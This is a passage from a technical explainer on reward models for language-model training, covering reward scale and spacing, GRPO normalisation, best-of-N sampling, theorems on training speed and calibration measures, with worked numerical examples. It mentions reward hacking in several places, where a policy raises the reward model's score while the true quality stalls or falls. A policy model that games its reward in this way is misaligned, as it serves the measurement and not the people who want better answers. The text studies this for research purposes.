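| Model 1 | 1 | 67%, 24%, 9% | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.27 |
| Model 2 | 0.79 | 51%, 45%, 4% | 1.47 | 1.42 | 0.21 |
| Model 3 | 10 | 67%, 24%, 9% | 1.58 | 2.00 | 1.10 |
| Model 4 | 1.3 | 69%, 15%, 16% | 1.53 | 1.66 | 0.42 |

The starting policy has an expected gold reward of 1, and no policy with a KL divergence of 0.266 can exceed 1.58. The policy trained with model 3 reaches that maximum, so the model's tenfold scale does no harm once β is adjusted. Model 2 orders every pair correctly but produces a worse policy than model 4, which gets one pair wrong. The policy trained with model 2 gives almost as much probability to B as to A, because model 2 assigns them nearly equal rewards. Model 4 misorders the two worst answers, but training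 with it lowers the probability of both.

The effect of a ranking mistake also depends on where it occurs. If model 2 gave 1.9 to A and 2 to B, its accuracy would fall to two pairs out of three, the same as model 4's. Its expected gold reward would fall from 1.47 to 1.41, while model 4's is 1.53. The 0.06 lost by reversing the near-tie is about half of the 0.11 that model 2 already loses from wrong spacing.

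Model 4's advantage over model 2 depends on how far the policy moves. Early in training, most of the possible improvement comes from moving away from C, and model 2 is very effective at producing that change. If β is high enough to keep the KL divergence below about 0.02, model 2 produces a slightly better policy than model 4. Further improvement has to come from choosing A over B, which model 2 does little to encourage. So even if we know all the rewards, we can't tell which model will produce the better policy without also knowing how much training will follow.

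The comparison at β = 1 is misleading. Model 4 appears to beat model 1, which is the gold reward, and model 3 appears to be the best by a wide margin. Their policies score higher because they have moved further from the starting point. This is harmless here because all four models correctly rank A first. In practice, a policy that moves far may produce answers that the reward model overrates. An experiment that uses the same β for every reward model therefore can't separate the quality of the rewards from how far their scale lets the policy move.

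### Different scales on different prompts

Adjusting β works only if the common factor is the same for every prompt. Suppose two prompts each have three answers with gold rewards of 2, 1 and 0. A reward model gives 2, 1 and 0 on the first prompt and 0.2, 0.1 and 0 on the second. Its accuracy is perfect and its relative spacing is right on both. But the logits for the first prompt initially move ten times as fast, and at β = 1 the optimal policy has an expected gold reward of 1.58 on the first prompt and only 1.07 on the second. Lowering β to 0.1 would raise the second prompt to 1.58 but leave the policy almost unrestrained on the first.

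Reward scales should differ between prompts when the true differences in quality do. If the best and worst answers to the second prompt really differ by only 0.2, a trainer trying to raise the average gold reward should spend less effort on that prompt. But margins also shrink when annotators are noisier, as in the earlier example of legal questions. Training then improves the legal answers less, even if the differences in quality are just as large. Prompts on which annotators never disagreed can have very large margins for the opposite reason, and they may then dominate the training.

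Developers commonly normalise the advantages by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, a measure of spread. According to *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, normalisation in reinforcement learning typically covers a whole batch of prompts. The advantages for every prompt are then divided by the same number, so the second prompt in the example still has a tenth of the influence of the first.

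### Dividing by the spread of each group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, normalises each prompt separately. The trainer samples a group of answers to one prompt and calculates

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Some developers apply the same formula before training with other methods. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) used it to normalise the rewards for each prompt before training with either PPO or GRPO.

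In a group that contains A, B and C once each, Model 1's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.82, so the advantages 1, 0 and −1 become 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Model 3's rewards have a standard deviation of 8.2 and give the same result. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, even if the scale differs from prompt to prompt, but keeps the relative spacing within the group. Model 2's advantages become 0.76, 0.65 and −1.41, so A and B remain close together, with C far below them. Model 4's become 1.41, −0.76 and −0.65.

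Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small reward differences. Rewards of 0.01, 0 and −0.01 have a standard deviation of 0.0082, so their advantages are 1.22, 0 and −1.22, the same as for rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Three almost interchangeable answers therefore produce as strong an update as one good, one average and one bad answer.

This helps only if the small differences are real. Under model 2, once the policy has nearly stopped writing C, about 74% of groups of four would contain only A and B, given the probabilities in the table above. In such a group, the division turns the margin of 0.1 into a full-sized push towards A, which has a higher gold reward than B. Under model 4, a group that contains only B and C produces an equally strong push towards C, the worst answer.

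Random errors in the rewards grow in the same way. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as a true value plus noise and argues that dividing by the standard deviation helps when rewards are reliable but does harm when they are noisy and close together. In its test with a Bradley-Terry-style reward, removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of the answers. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error in a prompt's estimated update when the division is used. The bound is proportional to the noise in the rewards divided by their variance (the square of the standard deviation). For the same amount of noise, a prompt with a tenth of the standard deviation therefore has a bound 100 times as high.

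A reward model's mistakes are likely to be most common where its margins are small, although small margins aren't necessarily noisy. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that judges will prefer the higher-scored answer only 50.5% of the time when the margin is 0.02. GRPO discards the information that the margin is small when all the scores in a group are this close.

The division also changes the relative weight of different prompts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows how for rewards that are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Without the division, the size of a prompt's update is proportional to the square of the standard deviation of its rewards. The division makes it proportional to the standard deviation. For example, if the policy tries each problem eight times, a problem with four correct attempts has a standard deviation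 of 0.5, and a problem with one correct attempt has 0.33. The first problem gets 2.3 times the weight of the second without the division, but only 1.5 times with it. On a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that very easy and very hard problems supply 13.9% of the training signal without the division and 24.7% with it.

Unlike the division, subtracting the group average does not change what the training optimises. Bay and Yearick show that it gives the RLOO advantage multiplied by a constant, which can be offset by adjusting the learning rate.

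*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* treats the extra weight that the division gives to very easy and very hard questions as a bias, and proposes Dr. GRPO, which omits the division. Lambert notes that questions the policy rarely answers correctly would then count for less, even though they can provide a valuable signal. With a learned reward model, the division also protects training from arbitrary differences in scale between prompts, but it removes any real differences in how much the choice of response matters.

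With GRPO, changing the reward scale is also no longer equivalent to changing β. Multiplying all the rewards by ten leaves the advantages unchanged, so β doesn't need to change with the reward model's scale and is instead set relative to the spread of rewards under the current policy. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) finds that in large groups the method effectively uses the reward divided by its standard deviation under the previous policy, and that training converges to a different policy from the one the exponential formula gives. Part of that difference comes from the form of GRPO's penalty.

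Even with an ordinary KL penalty, dividing by the standard deviation would weaken the penalty's effect as the policy improved. Under model 1, the standard deviation is 0.82 for the starting policy and 0.65 for the policy that gives A a probability of 67%. The division makes the same reward difference larger while the penalty stays the same, so a nominal β of 1 acts like a β of 0.82 at first and 0.65 later.

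Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that with two samples per prompt, dividing by the group's standard deviation keeps only the sign of the reward difference. The better answer always gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, whether the margin is 0.001 or 10. Models 1, 2 and 3 would then train the policy identically, and only model 4, with its reversed pair, would train it differently. The size of the margin is also lost in a larger group if the answers have only two distinct rewards. With three or more distinct rewards, the advantages reflect the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

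### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the answers, however large N is. Amini and colleagues derive the probability that it returns a given answer, which, if no two answers have the same reward, is equivalent to

(share of answers no better than this one)^N − (share of answers worse than this one)^N.

The shares measure how often the starting policy writes such answers. Any change to the rewards that preserves their order within a prompt leaves both shares unchanged, so the scale and spacing of the rewards have no effect. Differences in scale between prompts don't matter either, because the method never compares answers to different prompts.

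Best-of-N with N = 3 returns A 70% of the time, B 26% and C 4% under each of models 1, 2 and 3, for an expected gold reward of 1.67. Model 4 swaps the probabilities of B and C, which lowers the expected gold reward to 1.44. Model 2 therefore does better than model 4 in best-of-N, but worse in policy training with a KL divergence of 0.266.

Amini and colleagues point out that N plays a role similar to that of β. With N = 1 the policy is unchanged, and as N grows it approaches the single answer with the highest reward. The KL-penalised optimum has the same limits, staying near the starting policy when β is very large and approaching the highest-reward answer when β is very small. Between these extremes, the two methods distribute probability differently because best-of-N uses the ranks of the rewards, while the KL-penalised optimum uses the margins between them.

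A developer can also train a policy to imitate best-of-N sampling. Amini and colleagues show that this is closely related to ordinary KL-penalised training with β = 1 and the reward

(N − 1) × log(share of the starting policy's answers that are worse than this one).

This has the same form as the previous section's reward for best-of-N training data, so the differences between the new rewards depend on ranks and on N, not on the original margins. Errors of scale and spacing therefore don't affect the method, but it also ignores any accurate information in the margins.

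A reward model can improve answers more through best-of-N selection than through policy training. Hou and colleagues compared best-of-N with PPO training on four reasoning benchmarks, using their reward models and the same number of answers per prompt for both. Both improved as that number grew, but PPO training gained considerably less. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, which could be the optimiser as well as the rewards. Part of the explanation may be the spread of rewards among the policy's own answers, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) connects mathematically to the speed of training.

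## Proofs that an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly

Razin and colleagues study how long training takes to raise a policy's average gold reward by a chosen amount. This time depends on the reward variance, which is the variance of the rewards a reward model gives to answers sampled from the policy for one prompt. Reward variance equals half the average squared margin between two independent samples, so it is high when the reward model gives very different rewards to the answers the policy usually writes.

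A reward model can order every pair correctly and still have a low reward variance. Suppose a policy writes answers A and B equally often and answer C once in a thousand attempts, and the gold rewards are 1, 0 and −1. A reward model that gives them 1, 0.99 and −1 keeps the same order and range. Its reward variance is 0.004, compared with 0.25 for the gold reward, and training moves probability from B to A about a hundred times more slowly.

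### A lower bound on training time

The basic theorem covers any language model that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and picks each token from a softmax distribution. It measures training time as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, and it assumes that rewards lie between −1 and 1. For any chosen increase in the average reward,

training time ≥ K × (average reward variance)^(−1/3).

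The variance is measured under the starting policy and averaged over the training prompts. If this average falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum training time rises by a factor of 10. The bound applies to the time needed to increase either the gold reward or the reward model's own reward, with or without a KL penalty.

When the likely answers all have nearly the same reward, their advantages are close to zero, so the policy gradient is too. This doesn't prove that training is slow, because the gradient could grow quickly after a few steps. Razin and colleagues prove that the higher derivatives of the training objective, which control how fast the gradient can change, are also small when the reward variance is low. The policy therefore stays close to its starting point for a long time.

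The true training time can be much longer than the bound. Without a KL penalty, dividing every reward by 10 makes training take exactly 10 times as long, but it multiplies the bound by only 4.6. The factor K also shrinks with the square of the maximum answer length and with the square of the model's sensitivity to changes in its weights. For answers of up to 1,000 tokens, the length alone makes K a million times smaller than for a single token. The theorem is useful for showing how variance affects speed, but not for predicting how many steps a real run will need.

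It also assumes exact gradients and very small steps. With exact gradients, a developer could fix low variance by multiplying all the rewards by a constant. In practice, developers estimate the gradient from a few sampled answers, and when the variance is low, the estimate may be mostly noise. Multiplying the rewards amplifies that noise too. Razin and colleagues report that rescaling did not change the pattern of results in their preliminary experiments.

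The theorem applies to training on the ordinary objective, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In the example with A, B and C, more than 99% of groups of eight answers would lack C, so the division would magnify the 0.01 margin between A and B and remove most of the slowdown.

### A perfect ranking that trains slowly

A further theorem shows that, for the same starting policy, one reward model can order every pair of answers correctly and still take arbitrarily long to raise the gold reward, while another gets almost every pair wrong but raises it quickly. This result is for tabular policies, which have a separate logit for each complete answer.

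Razin and colleagues construct the slow model by giving nearly the same reward to every answer that the policy is likely to write, while keeping all the answers in the correct order. The lower bound on training time then implies that the policy improves slowly. The fast model gives one good answer a much higher reward than all the others. That answer's probability grows quickly however the model orders the others, and the time needed is at most proportional to 1 divided by the answer's starting probability.

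For example, suppose there are 1,000 possible answers, and the fast model puts the best one first but reverses the order of the other 999. The model correctly ranks only the 999 pairs that include the best answer, out of 499,500, so its accuracy is 0.2%. It still trains the policy well, because the policy only needs to learn that one answer is much better than the others.

The guarantee of fast training requires a very weak KL penalty. Suppose a good answer has a gold reward of 1 and a starting probability of 10%, the target average is 0, and the rarest answer has a probability of 0.1%. The theorem then applies only if β is below about 0.00006. Training might also be fast with a stronger penalty, but the proof doesn't show this.

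Both reward models are artificial, so the theorem doesn't show how often ordinary Bradley-Terry training produces similar ones. The full version of the theorem applies to almost any two accuracy levels and to any way of choosing the test pairs, so measuring accuracy on the policy's own answers would not avoid the problem.

Razin and colleagues stress that the theorem does not imply that accurate reward models are generally bad for training. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly. Accuracy also usually helps to prevent reward hacking, in which the policy gets more reward from the reward model while the gold reward stalls or falls. The inaccurate model in the example gives its second-highest reward to the worst answer, so a policy that never wrote the best answer would learn to write the worst one. The theorem concerns how long a policy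 takes to improve by a given amount, which matters most in short training runs. Developers often keep runs short because reward hacking tends to appear later.

### Why the best reward model depends on the starting policy

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Suppose a mathematics problem has two equally good solutions, one algebraic and one geometric. One reward model gives a high reward only to the algebraic solution, and another only to the geometric one. A policy that already writes the algebraic solution fairly often will learn quickly from the first reward model. It will learn very slowly from the second, which gives nearly all its answers the same low reward. The reverse is true of a policy that usually writes the geometric solution.

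Razin and colleagues prove for tabular policies that the best reward model for fast training can depend on the starting policy. They use two groups of starting policies with the same average gold reward, so the difference in speed can't come from one group being better at the start. If a policy gives the rewarded answer a probability of at most 1/T², the time it needs to improve grows at least in proportion to T, while with the better-suited reward model the time does not depend on T. No single ranking of reward models can therefore be right for every policy, even one based on perfect knowledge of the gold reward.

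### Errors that harm, do nothing or help

Accuracy penalises every misordered pair equally. Shang and colleagues instead classify errors by their effect on how quickly the gold reward rises. They analyse a single prompt with exact gradients, very small steps and no KL penalty.

| Effect | Error in the reward | What happens in training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A bad answer gets a higher reward than the best answer | The policy may learn the bad answer, which is reward hacking |
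| Harmful | A bad answer that is likelier than the best one gets a middling reward | Training can stall at the bad answer |
| Benign | An answer gets a wrong reward that is below the policy's starting average | The answer generally loses probability anyway |
| Benign | A very unlikely answer gets a wrong reward | The error has almost no influence |
| Beneficial | A mediocre answer that is likelier than the best one gets a low reward | Training can avoid stalling at the mediocre answer |

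An answer with a reward below the policy's starting average has a negative advantage, which stays negative because exact-gradient training never lowers the policy's average reward. Whether the reward is slightly or far too low therefore usually makes little difference. The exceptions are when the answer is actually the best one, and when it shares features with answers that training reinforces, in which case it may still gain probability.

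Shang and colleagues use these categories to design versions of accuracy that ignore some errors unlikely to do harm, and they test these versions in policy training. The categories depend on the gold reward and the policy's probabilities, so a list of preferred and rejected answers is not enough to assign every error to a category.

### How a fairly good answer stalls training

Shang and colleagues illustrate the beneficial error with an example in which the best answer has a gold reward of 1, a mediocre answer has 0.8, and the other answers have −1. Each answer's logit update is proportional to its probability times its advantage, so if the mediocre answer is much more likely than the best one, its logit grows faster despite its smaller advantage. The best answer then loses probability, even though its reward is above average. Once the policy almost always gives the mediocre answer, the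 rewards have almost no variance, and training nearly stops.

Suppose the policy's starting probabilities, which are invented here, are 0.1% for the best answer, 93.9% for the mediocre answer and 6% for a single bad answer. The best answer has the larger advantage (0.31 versus 0.11), but the mediocre answer's logit grows about 330 times as fast. Under the exact gold reward, the best answer's probability falls to about 0.001% before it recovers.

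The table compares training on the exact gold reward with training on a faulty reward that gives the mediocre answer −1, the same as the bad answer. The results come from solving the update equations with exact gradients and no penalty.

| Reward for the mediocre answer | Pairs in the right order | Reward variance at the start | Lowest average gold reward | Time until the best answer reaches 90% |
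|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (exact) | 3 of 3 | 0.18 | 0.69 | More than 400,000 |
| −1 (faulty) | 2 of 3 | 0.004 | 0.36 | About 280 |

The exact gold reward isn't always the fastest one to train on. The faulty reward is less accurate, has incorrect margins and starts with a much lower reward variance, but it leads to the best answer more than 1,000 times as fast.

Shang and colleagues point out that the gold reward in their theorem also has the higher starting variance, but training on it is slow because that variance collapses as the policy learns. This is compatible with the lower bound from Razin and colleagues, which shows that a low starting variance makes training slow but doesn't show that a high one makes it fast.

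However, the faulty reward treats the mediocre and bad answers as equally poor, so training on it temporarily makes the bad answer more common, and the average gold reward falls from 0.69 to 0.36 before rising. The exact reward quickly brings the average close to 0.8, so it produces the better policy in a run shorter than about 280 units of time.

According to the theorem, training with the exact gold reward can take longer than training with the faulty one by any chosen amount, if the best answer is unlikely enough at the start. With gold rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the theorem applies only when the best answer's starting probability, p, is below about one in a million, but in the invented example training also stalls severely at 0.1%. The proof shows that the time grows at least as fast as p^(−14/13) under the exact reward and at most as fast as p^(−1) under the faulty one. As p shrinks,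 the difference between these bounds grows without limit, but their ratio grows only slowly.

Exact gradients make the faulty reward look more useful than it might be in practice, because they include the best answer at every step, however rare it is. If the best answer has a probability of 0.1%, a real trainer that draws eight samples per prompt would at first sample it in about one of every 125 visits to the prompt. On the other visits, all eight answers would get −1, so the faulty reward would provide no useful information.

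The theorem also assumes that reinforcing one answer doesn't directly change the logits of the others. In real language models it does, because answers share words and ideas. If the mediocre and best answers have similar features, as a proof with a small gap and a complete proof might, reinforcing the mediocre one can raise the best one's logit too. Shang and colleagues find that when the features are extremely similar, training may need a middling reward for the mediocre answer to reach the best one. If the features point in opposite directions, the stall is longer and can be permanent.

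### Small pairwise error and large losses

These results concern training speed, but accuracy has a separate limitation when the goal is a high average gold reward. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* studies methods that choose among sampled answers without training the policy. It defines pairwise error as how often, on average, the reward model and the true reward disagree about which of two answers from the starting policy is better. If only one of the two rewards gives a tie, that counts as half a disagreement. Without ties, pairwise error is 1 minus the accuracy on such pairs.

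The paper proves that the loss in average true reward can be arbitrarily large even when the pairwise error is small. Suppose a reward model gives the same top reward to 10% of answers and zero to the rest. Most of the top group have a true reward of X, but the others, which make up 0.1% of all answers, are worthless. The pairwise error is only about 0.1%. The reward model scores the whole top group equally, so the method may pick the worthless answers most often. In that worst case, it loses at least 1% of X compared with a policy that gives only the valuable answers, and X can be arbitrarily large.

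This proof relies on unbounded rewards. If X were 1, the guaranteed loss in the example would be only 0.01. The proof shows that pairwise error does not measure how much reward can be lost when the reward model makes a mistake.

A reward model can also have accurate values but rank answers poorly. Suppose 10% of answers have a reward of 1 and the rest have almost identical rewards. Tiny random errors can then misorder about 20% of all pairs, even when the average squared error is arbitrarily small. This matters only if the people using the answers care about the differences between nearly tied ones.

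The paper's response is to judge policies by win rate, the probability that a policy's answer beats one from the starting policy, with half a point for a tie. This fits its view that comparisons may reveal nothing about the true reward beyond an order. For win rate, a small pairwise error does provide a guarantee. Best-of-N falls short of a comparison policy by at most a constant times

N × pairwise error × log(1 / pairwise error),

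plus a term for how far the comparison policy is from the starting policy. The paper also proves that no other method of choosing among samples can have a substantially better guarantee.

Win rate is a reasonable standard when a narrow win and a wide win are equally valuable. It's less suitable when rare failures are very harmful, because a policy that is slightly better 99% of the time and disastrous 1% of the time still wins 99% of comparisons. Evaluating the final policy only by win rate also doesn't fix slow training, because policy-gradient updates still depend on the reward margins.

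### Correct magnitudes or enough separation

None of the results on training speed require calibrated rewards. Doubling every reward of a well-calibrated model makes the model overconfident but also quadruples the reward variance. Training then takes half as long, given exact gradients and no penalty.

Calibration doesn't guarantee enough variance either. If a reward model reproduces the log-odds of every preference exactly, its reward variance is half the average squared log-odds between two answers drawn independently from the policy. Suppose the policy has only two answers and writes them equally often. The variance is about 0.3 when judges split 75 to 25 between them, but only about 0.0016 when they split 52 to 48. Slow training is reasonable in the second case if the answers are almost equally good, but it delays a real improvement if the judges are too noisy to detect a large difference.

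Fast training requires a reward model that gives sufficiently different rewards to the answers the policy actually writes, and those differences must push the policy toward higher gold reward. The stalling example also shows that a correct reward for a common, mediocre answer can slow training.

Correct magnitudes matter more when training includes a substantial KL penalty. The optimal policy then depends on how much better one answer is than another, because it trades reward against the penalty. In the stalling example with β = 0.1, moving all the probability to the best answer would incur a penalty of about 0.69 and raise the average gold reward by only 0.31. The optimal policy under the exact gold reward therefore gives the best answer only 0.8% of the time. The faulty reward would push the policy almost entirely to the best answer, and the penalty would exceed the gain in gold reward.

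## Measures of margin, calibration and agreement with a gold reward

Accuracy ignores the size of every margin, but researchers have proposed several measures that take it into account. Some need only the labels that accuracy uses, and others need a gold reward for every answer. Each detects something that accuracy misses, but can still give a good score to a reward model that would train a policy badly.

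The four invented reward models from the section on policy training make the measures easy to compare. They score three answers, A, B and C, whose gold rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Model 1 gives the gold rewards, model 2 gives 2, 1.9 and 0, model 3 gives 20, 10 and 0, and model 4 gives 2, 0 and 0.1. When every policy is at a KL divergence of 0.266 from its starting point, models 1 and 3 lead to the best policy, followed by model 4 and then model 2.

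### Average margin

The simplest measure is

average margin = average of (r_chosen − r_rejected).

A reward model that barely separates good answers from bad ones has a low average margin, even if its accuracy is perfect. But multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the average margin by ten, so model 3 has an average margin of 13.3 and model 1 has one of 1.33, although both lead to the same policy once β is adjusted.

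Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards removes the effect of scale, but the average margin can still fail to reflect bad spacing. In the three pairs A–B, B–C and A–C, the reward for B is subtracted once and added once, so it cancels out. Models 1 and 2 therefore have the same average margin, whatever reward model 2 gives B. A single large margin can also outweigh many mistakes. If a reward model gets nine pairs wrong by 0.1 and one pair right by 10, its average margin is 0.91 and its accuracy is 10%.

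### Log-loss and the Brier score

Log-loss is the Bradley-Terry training loss, measured on test pairs. The Brier score replaces the logarithm with a square:

log-loss = average of −log σ(margin)

Brier score = average of (1 − σ(margin))²

If judges disagree about a pair, both measures are lowest on average when each answer's predicted probability of being preferred equals the true share of judges who prefer it. They therefore penalise margins that are too large or too small.

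Even a perfect model can have a Brier score and log-loss above zero. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) make this point about the Brier score in *Know What You Don't Know*, a study of reward models that score partial solutions. If 75% of judges prefer A to B, a model that predicts exactly 75% has an expected Brier score of 0.19 and an expected log-loss of 0.56. A high value can therefore come from a poor model or from disagreement among judges.

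Log-loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Suppose a reward model orders 90% of pairs correctly, with a margin of size 8 on every pair, right or wrong. Its log-loss is 0.80, which is worse than the 0.69 of a model that gives every answer the same reward. Its Brier score is 0.10, much better than the constant model's 0.25. The results differ because a single mistake can add at most 1 to the Brier score's sum before averaging, while the amount it can add to log-loss has no upper limit.

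Log-loss combines errors of order, spacing and scale in one number. Temperature scaling can separate out the scale by multiplying all the rewards by one factor, chosen to minimise the log-loss on held-out pairs. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that attach probabilities to their decisions, shows that if at least one held-out item is wrong, very large factors make the loss rise, so a single best factor exists as long as the loss falls somewhere first. For Bradley-Terry rewards, the loss falls as the factor starts to increase from zero if, and only if, the average margin is positive. The log-loss that remains after scaling depends on order, spacing and the judges' own disagreement.

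### Expected calibration error

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort predictions into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare the average prediction in each bin with how often the predicted preference actually occurred:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |average prediction − observed frequency|.

Unlike log-loss, ECE can reach zero when judges disagree. It shows whether a model's confidence is too high or too low on average, which accuracy doesn't measure. But errors within a bin can cancel out, and the result depends on the choice of bins and the size of the test set. If a bin holds 25 independent pairs with a true preference rate of 75%, chance produces an average gap of about 0.07 even for a perfectly calibrated model.

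The table compares the measures so far. It assumes that differences in gold reward equal the judges' log-odds and that the three pairs are equally common. The average margin is the mean, over pairs, of the model's reward for the answer with the higher gold reward minus its reward for the other answer. ECE uses ten equal bins and includes each pair in both orders.

| Measure | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
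|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Average margin | 1.33 | 1.33 | 13.3 | 1.27 |
| Log-loss | 0.51 | 0.56 | 2.59 | 0.58 |
| Log-loss after the best rescaling | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Brier score | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

Model 3 has the worst log-loss, Brier score and ECE of the four models, although it leads to the same policy as the gold reward when β is ten times as large. Only the rescaled log-loss treats models 1 and 3 as equivalent.

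#### A constant reward can have no calibration error

A reward model that gives every answer the same reward predicts 50% for every pair. If the test set contains each pair in both orders, the first answer is preferred exactly half the time, so the ECE is zero. Park and colleagues note that, in general, a predictor that always returns the average puts all its predictions in one bin, where they match the observed frequency. But such a reward model can't train a policy, because every advantage is zero.

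*RewardUQ* (2026), which compares reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, explains why a test set should include each pair in both orders. The probability of preferring A to B is one minus the probability of preferring B to A, and the order in which the two are listed is arbitrary. Under the paper's definitions, a constant reward would get the best possible ECE, but it would also get the worst possible accuracy because a tie counts as a mistake.

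Using only one order can distort calibration measurements in a different way. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), a paper on control tasks, always puts the preferred item second, so its calibration diagrams cover only half the range of probabilities. If researchers bin the predicted probability of the preferred answer on such data, the observed frequency is 100% in every bin, and ECE becomes the average of 1 − σ(margin). A constant reward then has an ECE of 0.5, but larger margins on correctly ordered pairs always lower the error, even when judges are nearly evenly split.

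#### One factor can repair the error without changing the policy

Dividing all of model 3's rewards by ten reduces its ECE from 0.22 to zero. If the developer also divides β by ten, the optimal policy stays the same. A model's ECE can therefore be good or poor solely because of the scale of its rewards, which has no effect on training once β is adjusted.

*WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on conversations with users, converts margins to probabilities with the formula σ(a × margin + b). It fits a and b on half of a benchmark and reports an ECE below 3% on the other half. This suggests that larger margins go with fewer mistakes and that the fitted curve describes the relationship well, but it doesn't show that the original margins had the right scale. The paper also reports higher accuracy on pairs with margins above a threshold. Multiplying all the margins and the threshold by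 the same positive number would not change that result.

Rescaling can't fix every calibration error. Multiplying model 2's rewards by about 0.75, the factor that minimises its log-loss, lowers its ECE only from 0.11 to 0.08, and the rewards for A and B remain far too close together. ECE also understates the remaining error. The rescaled model predicts 81% for B over C, but judges prefer B 73% of the time. It predicts 82% for A over C, but judges prefer A 88% of the time. Both predictions fall in the same bin, so the two errors nearly cancel.

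Rescaling also fails when a model has discarded the differences between its predictions. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* describes a decision model that reports its probabilities only as whole percentages. In roughly 75% of cases it gives one option 100%, and temperature scaling cannot change those predictions.

#### When every label is correct, large margins look well calibrated

Calibration has a different meaning when one answer is objectively correct. Every careful judge should prefer a working program to a broken one, so the true preference rate is 100%, which no finite margin can match. A prediction of 90% can then describe only how often the reward model is right about similar pairs, not the share of judges who prefer the answer.

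Suppose a reward model always gives the correct answer to a prompt a higher reward than three incorrect ones, which all get the same reward. With a margin of 1, the model gives the correct answer a 48% chance of being the best, and its ECE over the four answers is 0.26. With a margin of 5, the chance is 98% and the ECE is 0.01. Multiplying the rewards by five lowers the ECE without changing how the model ranks the answers.

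If the model makes some mistakes, the best margin is finite and depends on the error rate. For a reward model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly, with a margin of the same size on every pair, ECE is zero at a margin of 2.2. A low ECE on objectively correct labels doesn't show that the margin reflects how much better an answer is, because one answer is correct whether the improvement is trivial or vital.

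### Calibration of existing reward models

*Calibrated Preference Learning* measured this kind of calibration on RewardBench 2. For each prompt, the researchers converted the rewards of the four answers into the probability that each was the correct one. Under the multi-answer version of the Bradley-Terry model, this is

P(answer i is best) = e^r_i / (sum of e^r_j over the four answers).

They pooled the predictions for all four positions and calculated ECE with ten equal bins. The paper's appendix prints the formula without the exponentials, but a reward model's raw outputs can be negative, so the printed formula would not always give probabilities. They excluded prompts with several correct answers, which don't fit this format, and two models trained with quantile regression, whose outputs don't have a Bradley-Terry interpretation.

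Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate. ECE agreed most closely with the overall leaderboard score, though imperfectly. Among the individual categories, agreement was strongest for Safety and for Focus, which tests whether an answer addresses the question, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. The paper suggests that answers in Safety and Focus can be partly right, so a model's confidence can follow their quality, while one small mistake can ruin a proof or break an instruction.

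ECE and accuracy should agree to some extent on this benchmark, because an accurate model with large margins gets a low ECE when every label is correct. But a constant reward also has an ECE of zero, because it gives each of the four answers a 25% chance and each position it scores is correct 25% of the time on average. Good calibration on the best of four answers also doesn't guarantee good calibration on pairs. Suppose a third of judges rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, A, C, and a third rank them C, A, B. Equal rewards correctly predict that each answer comes first a third of the time, but they also predict that half of judges prefer A to B, when two-thirds do.

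*Calibrated Preference Learning* leaves to future work the question of how calibration affects the fine-tuning of language models. Its results therefore don't establish whether a developer choosing between two equally accurate reward models should take the one with the lower ECE.

*RewardUQ* studied reward models that give both a single reward and a range of plausible rewards, which represents uncertainty from limited training data. It compared four ways to produce the range: an ensemble of 20 small output networks, an ensemble of 8 lightly modified copies of the language model, random removal of parts of a trained policy's final representation, and a Bayesian version of the usual output layer. It trained the models on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 examples and tested them on the original RewardBench.

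The paper calls a prediction confident if the ranges for the two answers don't overlap. It then combines confidence and accuracy in a ranking score:

ranking score = CT / (T + αF) − CF / (F + αT).

T and F are the numbers of correctly and wrongly ordered pairs, and CT and CF are the numbers of confident predictions in each group. Confident predictions raise the score when they are correct and lower it when they are wrong. Multiplying the rewards and their ranges by the same factor doesn't change the score, because the same ranges still overlap.

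The constant α sets how much accuracy matters. With α = 0, two models with 100 and 105 correct predictions out of 110 can both score 0.2, if they have the same share of confident predictions among their right answers and the same share among their wrong answers. With α = 1, a model that reports no uncertainty scores twice its accuracy minus one, so the score adds no information beyond accuracy. The researchers chose α = 0.2 as a compromise.

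None of the four methods was consistently best. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered most, and the methods that kept the language model fixed did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. ECE was mostly below 0.1 for all the methods. Smaller models made many predictions near 50% and were slightly overconfident in their stronger ones. The ranking score improved less and less as models grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

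The ECE values are low partly because the researchers chose the training settings by first applying an ECE limit of 0.05 on validation data. RewardBench favours pairs with a checkable answer, so the values mainly show that confidence roughly matches the models' error rates. *RewardUQ* also measures whether the observed frequencies stay within the predicted probability ranges, but a model that always gives a range of 0 to 100% would pass that test perfectly. The researchers deliberately trained no policies, to separate the quality of the uncertainty estimates from the complications of policy training.

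### Correlation with a gold reward

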